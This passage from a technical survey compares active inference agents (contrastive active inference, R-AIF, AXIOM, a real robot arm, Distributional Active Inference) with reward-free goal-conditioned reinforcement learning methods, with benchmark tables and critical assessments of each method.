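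Both networks practise on imagined paths, as in Dreamer, here of 6 to 10 steps. At each step t, the utility network learns to predict the target

Gₜ = G_NCE(sₜ) + γ[(1 − λ)u(sₜ₊₁) + λGₜ₊₁]

where u is the network's own estimate and γ = 0.99 is the discount factor. The parameter λ, set to 0.95, determines how far the target relies on the imagined path instead of the estimate. At the end of the path, the estimate stands in for everything that would follow. The actor shifts towards actions that lower Gₜ.

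After training, the agent chooses an action with one pass through the actor, however far away the goal is. It can also learn about goals beyond its ten imagined steps, because each state's estimated utility draws on the estimate for the next state. This also helps with the closed door: the view in front of it still matches the goal image badly, but its estimated utility can become good once the utility network has learned what comes next. This improvement comes from the utility network, not from contrastive training, which on its own pushes apart images from different moments, including those before and after the door opens.

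However, neither network receives the goal image as an input, so a designer who changes the goal has to retrain both, although the agent can keep its world model.

### Four agents and three tasks

Mazzaglia and colleagues compared four agents with similar networks and the same training routine. The agents differed in how they learned their states and in where their goals came from.

| Agent | How the world model learns | Source of the goal |
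|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Reconstructs images | Reward |
| Contrastive Dreamer | Matches images with states | Reward |
| Likelihood-based active inference | Reconstructs images | Goal image, compared pixel by pixel |
| Contrastive active inference | Matches images with states | Goal image, compared through the learned score |

Training began with 50 episodes of random actions. In the first task, from the MiniGrid collection, the agent had to reach a green corner square in an empty grid of 6 by 6 or 8 by 8 squares. It saw only the part of the grid around it. The reward was between 0 and 1, and was higher when the agent reached the square faster. The goal image showed the agent on the green square.

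In the Reacher task, a simulated two-link arm had to put its tip inside a sphere, which was large in the easy version and small in the hard one. The third task added distractions to the easy version by varying the colours and camera angle and playing a video in the background. The goal image still had the original plain blue background, so it never quite matched what the camera showed.

| Agent | MiniGrid | Reacher | Reacher with distractions |
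|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Learned quickly | Learned, but more slowly than the contrastive agents | Failed |
| Contrastive Dreamer | Learned quickly | Learned | Learned |
| Likelihood-based active inference | Average reward mostly below 0.4 | Failed in every run | Failed |
| Contrastive active inference | Similar to the Dreamer agents on the small grid, closer to them than to the likelihood-based agent on the large one | Learned fastest | Learned |

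The likelihood-based agent failed on the plain Reacher task because the background filled most of every image and never changed. Mazzaglia and colleagues calculated the value each agent assigned to various poses of the arm, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The likelihood-based agent, which matches pixels, gave the goal pose 1.00 and a completely different pose 0.98, so it had almost nothing to gain by moving. The contrastive agent gave clearly lower values to poses that looked less like the goal, probably because a background common to all the images doesn't help to tell them apart, so the agent mainly has to encode the arm's pose.

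With distractions, Dreamer's reconstructions instead contained many details of the video but missed the pose of the arm, as we would expect from the example of the tree and the cup.

The contrastive method also took less computation. The part of the network that links states with images needed 15.4 million multiply-and-add operations, compared with 212.2 million for reconstruction, and had about 1.3 million parameters instead of 4.5 million. The saving in total running time was much smaller. The two contrastive agents took 0.84 times as long as Dreamer, while the likelihood-based agent took 3.24 times as long. Dreamer reconstructs images only while it learns its world model, but the likelihood-based agent also generates an image for each imagined future state to compare it with the goal. Most of the contrastive agent's speed advantage over earlier active inference therefore came from not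 generating those images.

### How far the comparison supports active inference

The experiment separates the effect of the representation from that of the goal. On the distracting task, both contrastive agents succeeded and both reconstructing agents failed, whether they had a reward or a goal image. Contrastive learning therefore explains the robustness to distractions, and it helps a reinforcement learning agent just as much as an active inference agent. The choice between a reward and a goal image mattered a lot for the reconstructing agents on the first two tasks, but little for the contrastive ones.

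The result is still useful for active inference, because an agent that never saw a reward came close to agents trained on one, and learned faster on Reacher. But the comparison on Reacher was not quite even. The reward was sparse, while the match with the goal image changed with every arm movement and so worked like a dense reward. The goal image also contained more information than the reward, because it showed the solution. To take such a picture of a real robot, someone would first have to move the arm into the right pose.

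Mazzaglia and colleagues chose the goal images themselves and describe them as ad hoc. They also fixed the sphere's position so that a single image could serve as the goal throughout. The agent therefore learned to reach one pose, which is easier than finding a sphere that might be anywhere. They did not test whether the agent could pursue a new goal image without further training, and the actor's design suggests it could not.

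A more serious weakness, Mazzaglia and colleagues warn, is that an agent that has never seen the desired outcome may settle for the most similar state it knows. In the grid task, the contrastive agent gave high values to all four corners, and the highest to the corner with the green square. Mazzaglia and colleagues regard the corners as conceptually close to the goal, but the opposite corner is as far from it as the agent can get. The score measures resemblance to the goal rather than the number of steps needed to reach it. An agent that had never visited the green square might therefore stop in another corner, and without an information term it would have little reason to leave. Mazzaglia and colleagues proposed adding active exploration in later work, and also warned that a dense objective can trap an agent in a local optimum.

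The experiments were small even for 2021, and they used a version of Dreamer that is now several years out of date. Mazzaglia and colleagues also took most of the agent's structure from reinforcement learning, because they wanted to show that the techniques that had made reinforcement learning scale would work for active inference too. In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the applications of active inference in AI so far as extensions of existing model-based methods.

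### Which obstacles remain in 2026

Researchers have made the most progress on reducing the number of plans an agent must score. Besides actor networks, they now use sampling, as in the game-playing agent *AXIOM* (2025), and shorter lists of candidates. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (Fujii and Murata, 2025) compresses movements of 50 time steps into 64 abstract actions, such as moving a ball from a dish to a pan. The robot predicts the result of each action without simulating every step, so it can score all 64 in 2.37 milliseconds instead of 71.8. Because the abstract actions come from human demonstrations, the robot can choose only among the kinds of movement people have shown it.

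Contrastive learning has also worked outside simulation. A report by the Japanese research funder JST describes a 2024 robot that combines contrastive free energy with demonstrations by a human operator. It succeeded in 96% of its attempts to reach an object, compared with 71% for the previous method. But the problem of pixel distance remains, since Fujii and Murata's newer robot again reconstructs its camera images and scores outcomes by their squared pixel difference from a goal image.

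That robot keeps the information term that Mazzaglia and colleagues dropped, but the balance between information and goal depends on a number set by hand, the precision of the preferences. In one test, a closed pot might have contained a ball. The robot carried on with its task when the precision was 100 and opened the lid to look when it was 0.0001. Fujii and Murata acknowledge that they have not yet shown that such exploration helps the robot complete a task.

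Distant goals are also difficult. A utility network extends the horizon, but discounting weakens the signal so much that, with γ = 0.99, a goal 500 steps away counts for less than 1% as much as one the agent could reach immediately. In *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026), an agent that planned at a single level did worse on longer paths through a maze, while one that also planned with larger-scale states and actions reached every goal. Nuijten and de Vries also expect hierarchies to help, but found them hard to train because the upper levels make few decisions and so have little to learn from. In their preliminary tests, a third level learned nothing useful within 100 episodes.

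Measuring uncertainty is probably the problem furthest from being solved. Nuijten and de Vries's formula for the information gain covers only the last layer of each network, and they write that their results "do not show a method that scales". The main obstacle they identify is that the agent has to retrain its networks on all its data every 100 steps. The model stays fixed between retrainings, so the agent can continue for up to 100 steps with a plan that its latest observations have contradicted.

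## Active inference agents for games and robots since 2024

A single goal image, like the one Mazzaglia and colleagues used, works only if the finished task always looks the same. But the door a robot has to open, or the block it has to lift, may be somewhere new each time. Agents built since 2024 take their preferences from other sources, including recorded successes, game scores and ordinary reward functions. They are also tested against stronger opponents than the early deep agents were.

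### R-AIF and preferences learned from successes

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *R-AIF*, trained simulated robots on tasks with camera images, continuous movements and sparse rewards. Their agent has a world model much like Dreamer's and a second network, the preference model, that predicts which state the agent should aim for next. The preference model doesn't receive the agent's actions, so it learns how a successful attempt unfolds but not which motor commands produce it.

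The preference model starts from a small set of successful recordings and then learns from the agent's own attempts. After each episode, the agent gives every step a number ρ. In a successful episode, ρ is positive, and it is highest at the moment of success and lower for earlier steps. In a failed episode, ρ is negative and furthest from zero at the end. If s is the world model's state and ŝ is the preference model's, training minimises

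−ρ × sim(ŝ, s)

where sim is the cosine similarity of the two states, a number between −1 and 1. Successes therefore pull ŝ towards the states the agent passed through, and failures push it away. For successful steps, the loss also includes a divergence that teaches the preference model to predict the next state. The world model can decode each preferred state into a picture, so the agent in effect produces a new goal image at every step.

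An actor network and a critic network then learn to maximise the discounted sum of

r + sim(s, ŝ) − IG

where r is the task's reward and IG is the information gain. On most of the tasks, r is −1 at every step until the robot succeeds. If a movement raises the similarity from 0.2 to 0.8, the first two terms rise from −0.8 to −0.2, although the reward has not changed. The learned preference therefore works like a dense reward that nobody had to write. But it doesn't have the potential-based form that Ng and colleagues found, so nothing guarantees that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

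The information gain has the opposite sign from the one in expected free energy (EFE). Nguyen and colleagues explain that the agent should take actions it is more certain about, and compare this to homeostasis, the way a living body keeps its internal conditions stable. But an agent that avoids what it doesn't understand stays uncertain about it, so exploration has to come from two other terms, which reward unpredictable next states and varied actions, each with a weight of 0.0003. Rewarding unpredictable states also brings back the problem of the television that shows random noise.

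The tests covered 16 tasks: the mountain car, 13 tasks from Meta-World (a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm), and two from robosuite, another simulator. Each agent trained for one to five million steps, with four random seeds per task. R-AIF had a higher success rate than DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, on nine tasks and the same rate, to one decimal place, on the other seven. The table shows some of these results.

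| Task | R-AIF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% |
| Mountain car | 100% | 90% |
| Pull a lever | 100% | 70% |
| Push an object | 60% | 10% |
| Pick up and place an object | 10% | 0% |
| Open a door (robosuite) | 100% | 0% |
| Lift a block (robosuite) | 40% | 0% |

On some easy tasks DreamerV3 was slightly quicker. It closed the drawer in about 16 steps, for example, and R-AIF took about 18.

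The large differences on the robosuite tasks are hard to credit to active inference, because R-AIF started with recordings of about 40 successful episodes of each task. It also had about 6 of each Meta-World task and 22 of the mountain car. Nguyen and colleagues describe collecting these recordings only for R-AIF. They note that DreamerV3 improved on the mountain car only after random exploration had given it enough successes. A fairer comparison would have put the same recordings in DreamerV3's memory. The comparison with older active inference agents is more encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues adapted two of them to these tasks, including Millidge's 2019 agent, and neither solved the mountain car.

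R-AIF learns its preferences, but somebody still has to define success for each task, and the agent still receives a sparse reward. The recordings came from reinforcement learning agents that had trained on an easier version of each task, in which they could observe the full state. A reward function therefore shaped the preferences before the active inference agent started to learn, as in Shin and colleagues' work.

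### AXIOM, an agent without neural networks

*AXIOM*, which Conor Heins and colleagues published in May 2025, describes a game-playing agent of the same name. The researchers work with VERSES, a company that builds on active inference and so has a commercial interest in the result. The agent learns from one frame at a time by updating *mixture models*. A mixture model represents data as coming from several sources, called components, and computes which component most probably produced each data point. The agent uses no neural networks, gradient descent or store of past experience.

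AXIOM has four of them:

- **The slot model** divides the frame into objects. It describes every pixel by its colour and position, and explains groups of similar pixels as one blob with a centre, a colour, a width and a height.
- **The identity model** sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one red ball applies to every red ball.
- **The transition model** holds a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, that all objects share. Each motion is a linear rule that calculates an object's next state from its present one.
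- **The recurrent model** predicts which motion comes next and what reward follows. It uses the object's type, position and speed, the nearest other object and the agent's action.

AXIOM reduces each object in a 210-by-160-pixel frame to ten continuous numbers and a few labels, so it doesn't use capacity on irrelevant pixels. This works because every object in these games has a single colour.

AXIOM adds components as data arrives. It calculates how probable each new data point is under every existing component, and if even the highest probability falls below a threshold, it creates a new component for that point. For example, suppose a ball has so far only flown in straight lines and now bounces off a paddle. None of the stored motions fits the reversal, so AXIOM adds a new one after a single bounce. A neural network would normally need many examples to learn the same thing.

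Every 500 frames, AXIOM tests whether it can merge any of up to 2,000 pairs of components in its recurrent model, so that it doesn't keep a separate one for each event. It generates data from its own model and accepts a merger if the simpler model predicts rewards and motions at least as well. For example, if the ball touches the bottom of the screen in five places and the player loses a point each time, the recurrent model may at first hold five components, none of which applies to a sixth place. After enough mergers, AXIOM can predict that the player will lose a point wherever the ball touches the bottom.

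AXIOM chooses an action by simulating between 64 and 512 possible futures and looking for the lowest EFE. The goal term comes from the game's score, so the preferences are a reward function that the game's designer wrote. The information term measures how much the agent would learn about its recurrent model by following a plan. The paper's formula makes this term a penalty, but the text treats it as a bonus, so the sign in the formula is presumably a misprint.

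### Ten games in 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten games they had created with the help of a language model. In each game, the player controls one object among several, and objects move smoothly and occasionally interact. They compared AXIOM with DreamerV3 and BBF, a model-free agent designed to learn from little data. The table shows the total reward over the first 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. The last two columns show AXIOM without its information term and without merging.

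| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | No information gain | No merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 | −87 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 | −34 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 | −67 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 | 165 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 | 141 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 | 48 |
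| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 | 197 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 | −45 |

AXIOM led by a wide margin on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt, but its average was below those of both BBF and DreamerV3 on Cross and Drive. Heins and colleagues' own numbers therefore contradict their statement that its average was higher than or on par with both opponents' in every game. The results also concern speed of learning more than final skill, because BBF and DreamerV3 eventually improved on the games where they seemed to do no better than chance at 10,000 steps.

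Merging mattered a great deal on Gold and Hunt, where the agent has to apply what it learned in one part of the screen to the rest. AXIOM scored higher without the information term in eight of the ten games. In most of these the difference was no larger than the variation between runs, but on Cross and Drive it was clearly larger. Heins and colleagues explain that the term leads the agent into informative situations in which it loses points. The term did speed up learning on Bounce.

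They also suggest that merging hurts performance on Cross because it happens early and discourages exploration. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the same table, where the agent with no information term scored best on Cross.

These results don't contradict Nuijten and de Vries, whose agent needed information gain to find distant, sparse rewards. Heins and colleagues designed their games so that success would not depend on difficult exploration, and an agent that gains or loses points as it plays has less need for a separate incentive to explore.

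AXIOM has the advantage of being small, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF. But AXIOM also had to plan, which took another 252 to 534 milliseconds, so its total time per step was two to four times BBF's.

People can also read what the agent has learned. The researchers could plot where on the screen it expected to gain or lose points. In Explode, they also tested changing the shape or colour of objects halfway through training. Changing the shape made little difference. When the colour changed, the agent treated the objects as new types and had to relearn their behaviour, unless the researchers told it to identify objects by shape alone.

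### How much of AXIOM's success comes from its designers

Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered AXIOM's basic assumptions rather than having the agent discover them. The agent assumes that the world consists of separate objects, that they move in roughly linear ways and that each one interacts mainly with its nearest neighbour. These assumptions suit the games well, but the same researchers also designed the games.

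One of their experiments shows how much such knowledge can contribute. AXIOM normally learns how close two objects must be to affect each other, but in this experiment the researchers set the distance by hand for each game. The average score rose in nine of the ten games and was higher than both opponents' in all ten. The games came with scores, so the researchers didn't need to design rewards. They worked on the structure of the model instead, which is where de Vries thinks engineers' effort should go, but they still had to do this work for each game.

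*Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) cites AXIOM's better planning performance but describes its tests as "simplified Atari-style games". AXIOM assumes that each object is a single-coloured blob, which would fit real camera images poorly. It might divide a cup with highlights, a shadow and a printed pattern into several objects. Heins and colleagues name Atari games and Minecraft as future targets, and expect their agent will first need a way to infer its basic assumptions from data.

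### A real robot that plans ten seconds at a time

Fujii and Murata's robot arm chooses among 64 abstract actions, each lasting ten seconds. A network learns these actions from human demonstrations. It compresses each recorded movement into a short list of numbers, then approximates that list by adding a code from one set of eight to a correction from another set of eight, which gives 64 combinations. A decoder can turn any combination back into joint angles.

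The world model works on two timescales. Its slow states change gradually, and Fujii and Murata expected them to represent the overall progress of the task, such as where the balls and the lid are. Its fast states follow momentary details. An additional network, the abstract world model, takes the current state and one of the 64 actions and predicts the slow state at the end of the movement in one step. It learns this from the main world model, which simulates the movements step by step during training, so the robot doesn't have to wait for that simulation when it acts.

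The robot then picks the action with the lowest EFE for its goal image and carries out the whole movement.

The test scene had a dish, a pot with a lid, a pan and one or two coloured balls. To record the training data, people controlled the robot remotely and demonstrated pairs of movements, such as opening the lid and then moving a ball. They repeated each valid pair five times, which amounts to at least 540 recordings of 20 seconds each, or about three hours of movement. The method used no hand-written reward, but it required someone who could do every task and supply a picture of each goal.

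A trial counted as a success if the ball or lid reached its goal position within 50 time steps, enough time for one planned movement. The table compares the full system with two reduced versions and with a diffusion policy, a network that imitates demonstrations by gradually turning random noise into a sequence of actions.

| System | Red ball | Blue ball | Open lid | Close lid | All 164 trials |
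|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61% | 74% | 75% | 100% | 71% |
| One timescale only | 41% | 51% | 75% | 58% | 51% |
| No abstract world model | 40% | 21% | 83% | 67% | 37% |
| Diffusion policy | 19% | 26% | 25% | 50% | 24% |

The abstract world model made the robot more accurate as well as faster. Without it, the robot evaluated the same kinds of movement by simulating them step by step, and its predictions were more often inconsistent. Only the result for opening the lid went the other way, probably because of a single trial out of about a dozen.

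Most of the full system's failures came from wrong predictions. In some trials, the robot closed its gripper on nothing and moved to the right place as if it were holding the ball, because it had predicted that this would work. In another case, the model predicted red balls on both the dish and the pan, although the scene contained only a blue one. The demonstrators had never tried that movement with an empty pot, so the model had no data on what would happen. These failures on a real robot show that an agent with correct preferences can still fail if its model is faulty.

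Fujii and Murata also tested their method in CALVIN, a simulated environment with a sliding door, a drawer and lights. Its overall success rate was 37.5%, only slightly above the diffusion policy's 34.8%, but the two differed much more on individual tasks. The active inference agent succeeded in 94% of drawer trials, compared with 68% for the diffusion policy, and in 44% of slider trials, compared with 2%. But it never switched the light bulb on or off, which the diffusion policy did 53% of the time. One likely reason is that the method compares images with the goal image pixel by pixel, and an open drawer changes many more pixels than a lit bulb.

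The information term could have little effect on the robot's choices when its preferences were strong, so the robot looked into the closed pot only at a very low precision. The fast state has eight variables with eight possible values each, so it can hold at most 8 × ln 8 = 16.6 nats of information. At a precision of 100, the difference in EFE between moving the ball and looking into the pot was about 103,000 nats.

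### Distributional Active Inference

Akgül and colleagues judge that active inference has "not delivered major practical gains in state-of-the-art RL" and that its practical applications have mostly rederived exploration bonuses that reinforcement learning already had. Their own algorithm, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps the reward function and drops the model of transitions.

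It builds on *distributional reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns the distribution of returns an action might bring, not just the average. Suppose one way of gripping the cup always earns 5 points and another earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Both grips average 5 points, but their distributions differ because the second can lead to two very different outcomes. By learning these distributions, the agent learns something about what might happen without predicting images or states.

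The agent represents such a distribution by estimating its *quantiles*. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that the return exceeds one time in ten. During training, the penalty is 0.9 for an estimate that is 1 point too low and 0.1 for an estimate that is 1 point too high, which pushes the estimate up to the right level. Akgül and colleagues add a learned probability distribution over the size of the errors for each situation and action. Where the agent expects large errors, each error has less influence on what it learns.

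The connection to active inference is theoretical. Akgül and colleagues start from a variational free energy with a distribution over desired outcomes, and make that distribution proportional to the exponential of the return. This is the standard way to convert a reward into a preference, with a temperature of 1. They then show that an agent can capture the benefits of planning in a compact state space by learning distributions of returns, without having to model the transitions.

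The main theorem describes when a compact representation should speed up learning. In ordinary distributional reinforcement learning, each update multiplies the distance between two estimates of the returns by at most γ, the discount factor. With a compact representation, this limit becomes γ × L_E × L_D, where L_E and L_D limit how far encoding and decoding can stretch distances. If γ is 0.99 and L_E × L_D is 0.9, ten updates leave at most 32% of the original distance, compared with 90% without the compact representation. But if the representation leaves out too much, the decoder has to stretch distances to compensate, and the advantage can disappear.

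Results in a small grid world were consistent with the theorem. The agent saw a two-dimensional position, but a single hidden number determined everything relevant to the reward. As the grid grew, a model-based method and an ordinary distributional method both failed, while the new algorithm still reached the goal. In a version without this hidden structure, the methods performed about equally well on long routes.

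The larger test used 19 simulated control tasks, including some with soft robots and some with walking robots. In some of the walking tasks, the agent could see the robot only through a camera. The table gives each method's average rank by final return, where 1 is best. DTD3 is the same algorithm without the active inference component, and the other three are established reinforcement learning methods.

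| Tasks | Distributional Active Inference | DTD3 | DSAC | DRND | DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with soft robots | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 | not tested |
| 7 with walking robots | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 | not tested |
| 5 with camera images | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

The comparison with DTD3 is the most informative because it isolates the added component, which increased computing time by about 12%. The gain was largest with camera images. However, average ranks don't show how much better the top-ranked method was, and Akgül and colleagues report that on some tasks their method was only comparable to the others. Their deep-learning baselines did not include a world-model agent such as Dreamer.

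The result is debatable evidence for active inference. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has no explicit EFE or information-gain bonus. It explores through random noise in its actions and, they argue, through its uncertainty about the size of its errors. Free energy helped them find a better reinforcement learning algorithm, but its goal is an ordinary reward, so it does not reduce the work of specifying goals.

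### The scale of reward-trained agents

Reward-trained world-model agents work on much larger problems than active inference agents do. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 actions. By comparison, AXIOM took about 10,000 actions in its entire training on a game, an episode in R-AIF's robot tasks lasted about 500 steps, and Fujii and Murata's robot carried out about 50 actions in a trial.

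Part of this difference was deliberate. AXIOM's test measures how much an agent can learn from very little experience, which matters for a physical robot, and DreamerV3's 420 million parameters helped it little there. The robot arm also worked with real objects, while Dreamer 4 played a simulated game. But none of these tests shows that an active inference agent can handle a world as varied as Minecraft.

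The systems that came closest to standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, R-AIF and Distributional Active Inference, both kept a reward function, and neither rewarded information gain.

| System | Input | Source of the goal | Use of information gain | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-AIF | Camera images of simulated robots | About 6 to 40 successful episodes per task, plus a sparse reward | Subtracted from the score; entropy terms drive exploration | Higher success rate than DreamerV3 on 9 of 16 tasks and equal on 7 |
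| AXIOM | Frames from simple games | The game's score | Added as a bonus; average score higher without it in 8 of 10 games | Clear lead in 4 of 10 games after 10,000 steps, behind both opponents in 2 |
| Fujii and Murata's robot | Camera images of a real robot arm | A goal image for each trial, with actions from human demonstrations | Part of each plan's score, with a weight set by hand; effect on success not tested | 71% success, compared with 24% for a diffusion policy |
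| Distributional Active Inference | Robot states or camera images, all simulated | A reward function | No explicit term | Best average rank in all three groups of tasks |

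## Reaching goal states by self-supervision without active inference

Most active inference agents built since 2024 still rely on a hand-written reward. Other researchers have dropped such rewards without adopting active inference. Their agents receive a goal state or image and learn to reach it from their own experience or from recordings of robots.

### Learning from goals reached by accident

In *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, the policy receives a goal along with its observation, so one network can learn to reach many goals. The reward is usually sparse, so a robot arm that never gets a cup onto a shelf learns nothing from the reward. Each failed attempt still shows how to put the cup wherever it ended up. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) introduced *hindsight relabelling*, which trains the policy on these attempts as if the cup's final position had been the goal.

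Suppose the goal is the shelf, and after 50 steps the arm leaves the cup at the left edge of the table. Every step earns a reward of 0. The agent then stores the attempt again with "cup at the left edge" as the goal, and the last step now earns 1. As *GCHR* (2025) sets out formally, any state the arm reached can serve as a goal for the steps before it, so one failure provides many successful examples. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, it can apply some of what it learns about the left edge to places nearer the shelf. The relabelled goals also become harder during training, because a more skilled arm reaches places that a random one rarely does. In the original experiments, relabelling worked better with sparse rewards than with shaped ones.

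Relabelling doesn't solve exploration. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the goal's distance, so the agent may only learn from its failures. Someone also usually has to write the test for whether the agent has reached the goal, including how close it must get.

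### Contrastive reinforcement learning

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, removed that test from training as well. Their agent repeats these steps:

1. It picks a state s and the action a it took there, and pairs them with a state from later in the same attempt. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the later state comes about 100 steps afterwards on average.
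2. It also pairs s and a with a state that followed some other, randomly chosen moment.
3. A critic network turns s and a into one list of numbers and the later state g into another. Their dot product is the score f(s, a, g). Training raises the score for real pairs and lowers it for random ones.
4. A policy network, which receives the current state and a goal, shifts towards actions with higher scores for that goal.
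5. The agent uses the new policy to collect more experience.

This is contrastive learning, as in the agent of Mazzaglia and colleagues. Their agent matched a state with an image from the same moment, so its score measured resemblance, whereas the critic here matches an action with what came later. It can therefore give the view of a closed door a high score for the room behind it, if the agent has often gone through the door.

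The best possible critic has a simple form:

f(s, a, g) = ln [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

where p(g | s, a) is the probability of finding the agent in state g at a later moment, with sooner moments counting for more, and p(g) is the same probability averaged over all the agent's experience. Suppose the cup is on the shelf at 2% of later moments after the arm lifts it, at 0.5% after the arm pushes it, and at 0.1% overall. Lifting scores ln 20 = 3.0 and pushing scores ln 5 = 1.6, so the policy shifts towards lifting. If the cup were on the shelf ten times less often overall, both scores would rise by 2.3 and the choice would be the same. The agent can therefore ignore p(g), which is hard to estimate.

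The method has an implied reward,

r(s, a) = (1 − γ) × p(next state = g | s, a)

which is the probability of being in the goal state one step later, times a constant. The discounted sum of these rewards is exactly p(g | s, a), so a critic that tells real pairs from random ones has already estimated the return. Nobody has to write the reward or even calculate it. Its form is the same for every task, and only g changes.

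The guarantee is weaker than the formula suggests because the critic learns from attempts at many goals. It therefore estimates the chance of reaching g under a mixture of past policies, not under a policy directed at g. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the policy improves only if the agent discards some of its training examples. Discarding them sometimes made results worse, so the main experiments keep them.

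In those experiments, only contrastive agents solved the hardest simulated arm task, moving an object from one bin to another, when the input was a list of positions. With camera images they succeeded less than half the time, but the rival methods made no progress. The contrastive agents could also cope with hidden information to some extent. When the camera was mounted on the moving arm and could not see the puck at the start, success at pushing the puck fell from 75% to about 35%.

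### One hard goal

People often give a goal-conditioned agent practice goals ranging from easy to hard, which take some work to design. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave a contrastive agent only the hard goal and expected it to fail. Until the agent has reached the goal, its critic has no sound basis for scoring it, and nothing in the method explicitly rewards exploration.

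The experiments used three robot arm tasks (putting a lid on a box, moving a block between bins and inserting a peg) and a spiral maze. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task or 400,000 at the maze. Averaged over five runs, the contrastive agent first succeeded after 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. Before its first success, it learned to move its hand, then to push the object and then to pick it up. It did better than the same algorithm with a range of practice goals chosen by people.

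Soft actor-critic rarely reached the goals, whether it used sparse rewards, relabelling or dense rewards. But earlier methods had solved the arm tasks with dense rewards, so the comparison does not show that dense rewards are useless for those tasks.

Liu and colleagues could not explain why the agent explored. Exploration mostly disappeared when they replaced the dot product in the critic with a single network that received state, action and goal together. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. The learned representations change the agent's implicit rewards to favour exploration before the agent has reached the goal and returning to the goal afterwards. In controlled experiments, they traced this effect to compressed, low-rank representations of the states rather than to neural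 networks as such.

This kind of exploration depends on the goal. When the researchers gave the agent an impossible goal in a maze, it tried to reach it, became stuck and left much of the maze unvisited. An agent that sought information would have had a reason to look elsewhere. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) instead uses a contrastive model to build an explicit exploration reward, which is high where the agent's current state and action are poor predictors of where it will go next.

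### Deeper networks

Reinforcement learning agents usually have networks of two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. The table shows how many of 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal in five of their ten simulated tasks.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
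| Arm moves an object between bins | 38 | 219 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid moves to a goal | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a large maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The improvement often came in jumps. With a four-layer network, a humanoid threw itself towards the goal. With 16 layers it walked there, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall. In one maze, the shallow critic gave high scores to positions that were close to the goal in a straight line but blocked by a wall, while the 64-layer critic's scores followed the route through the maze. A contrastive score can therefore still reflect nearness rather than progress if the network is too small.

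To find out why depth helped, Wang and colleagues had one agent collect experience while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Depth improved both exploration and learning, and good performance required both improvements.

The gains have limits. Deeper networks did little for soft actor-critic, with or without relabelling, and mostly did not help contrastive agents that learned from fixed recordings. Training in one humanoid maze took about 3 hours with four layers and 134 hours with 1,024. The agents also received lists of up to 268 numbers as input rather than camera images.

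In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) try to extend the method to longer tasks. They say that even very deep contrastive agents struggle with distant goals because of a conflict built into the contrastive loss. They replace this loss with another classification method, which maximises the time the agent spends at its goal.

### Planning towards a picture

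A contrastive agent learns by trial and error in the environment where it will work. Other agents learn a world model from recordings, then plan towards a given goal image without further training for each new goal. They avoid the trouble with pixel distances by comparing *features*, the lists of numbers that a pretrained network produces for each part of an image.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gets its features from an unchanged copy of DINOv2, a network that others had trained on images without labels. It trains only a second network, which predicts the next features from recent features and actions. To plan, the agent samples action sequences and refines the best ones, as Tschantz and colleagues' 2019 agent did. It scores each sequence by the squared distance between the final features it predicts and those of the goal image.

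The model succeeded in 90% to 98% of attempts in four simulated tasks. A version of DreamerV3 without rewards matched it in two simple mazes, but succeeded in only 30% of attempts at pushing a T-shaped block into place, compared with the model's 90%. The model's success at pushing the block fell to 44% when its features were one list of numbers for the whole image instead of one for each patch. It also generalised better to new maze layouts (82%) than to new object shapes (34%), because it had trained on only four shapes. Zhou and colleagues note that the recordings must cover enough of what can happen, which is difficult in complex environments.

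*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to real robots. Its image network first learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the features of hidden parts of each clip. Because it predicts features instead of pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details such as the leaves of a tree. A predictor with 300 million parameters then learned from under 62 hours of robot video, with no rewards, task labels or record of which attempts had succeeded.

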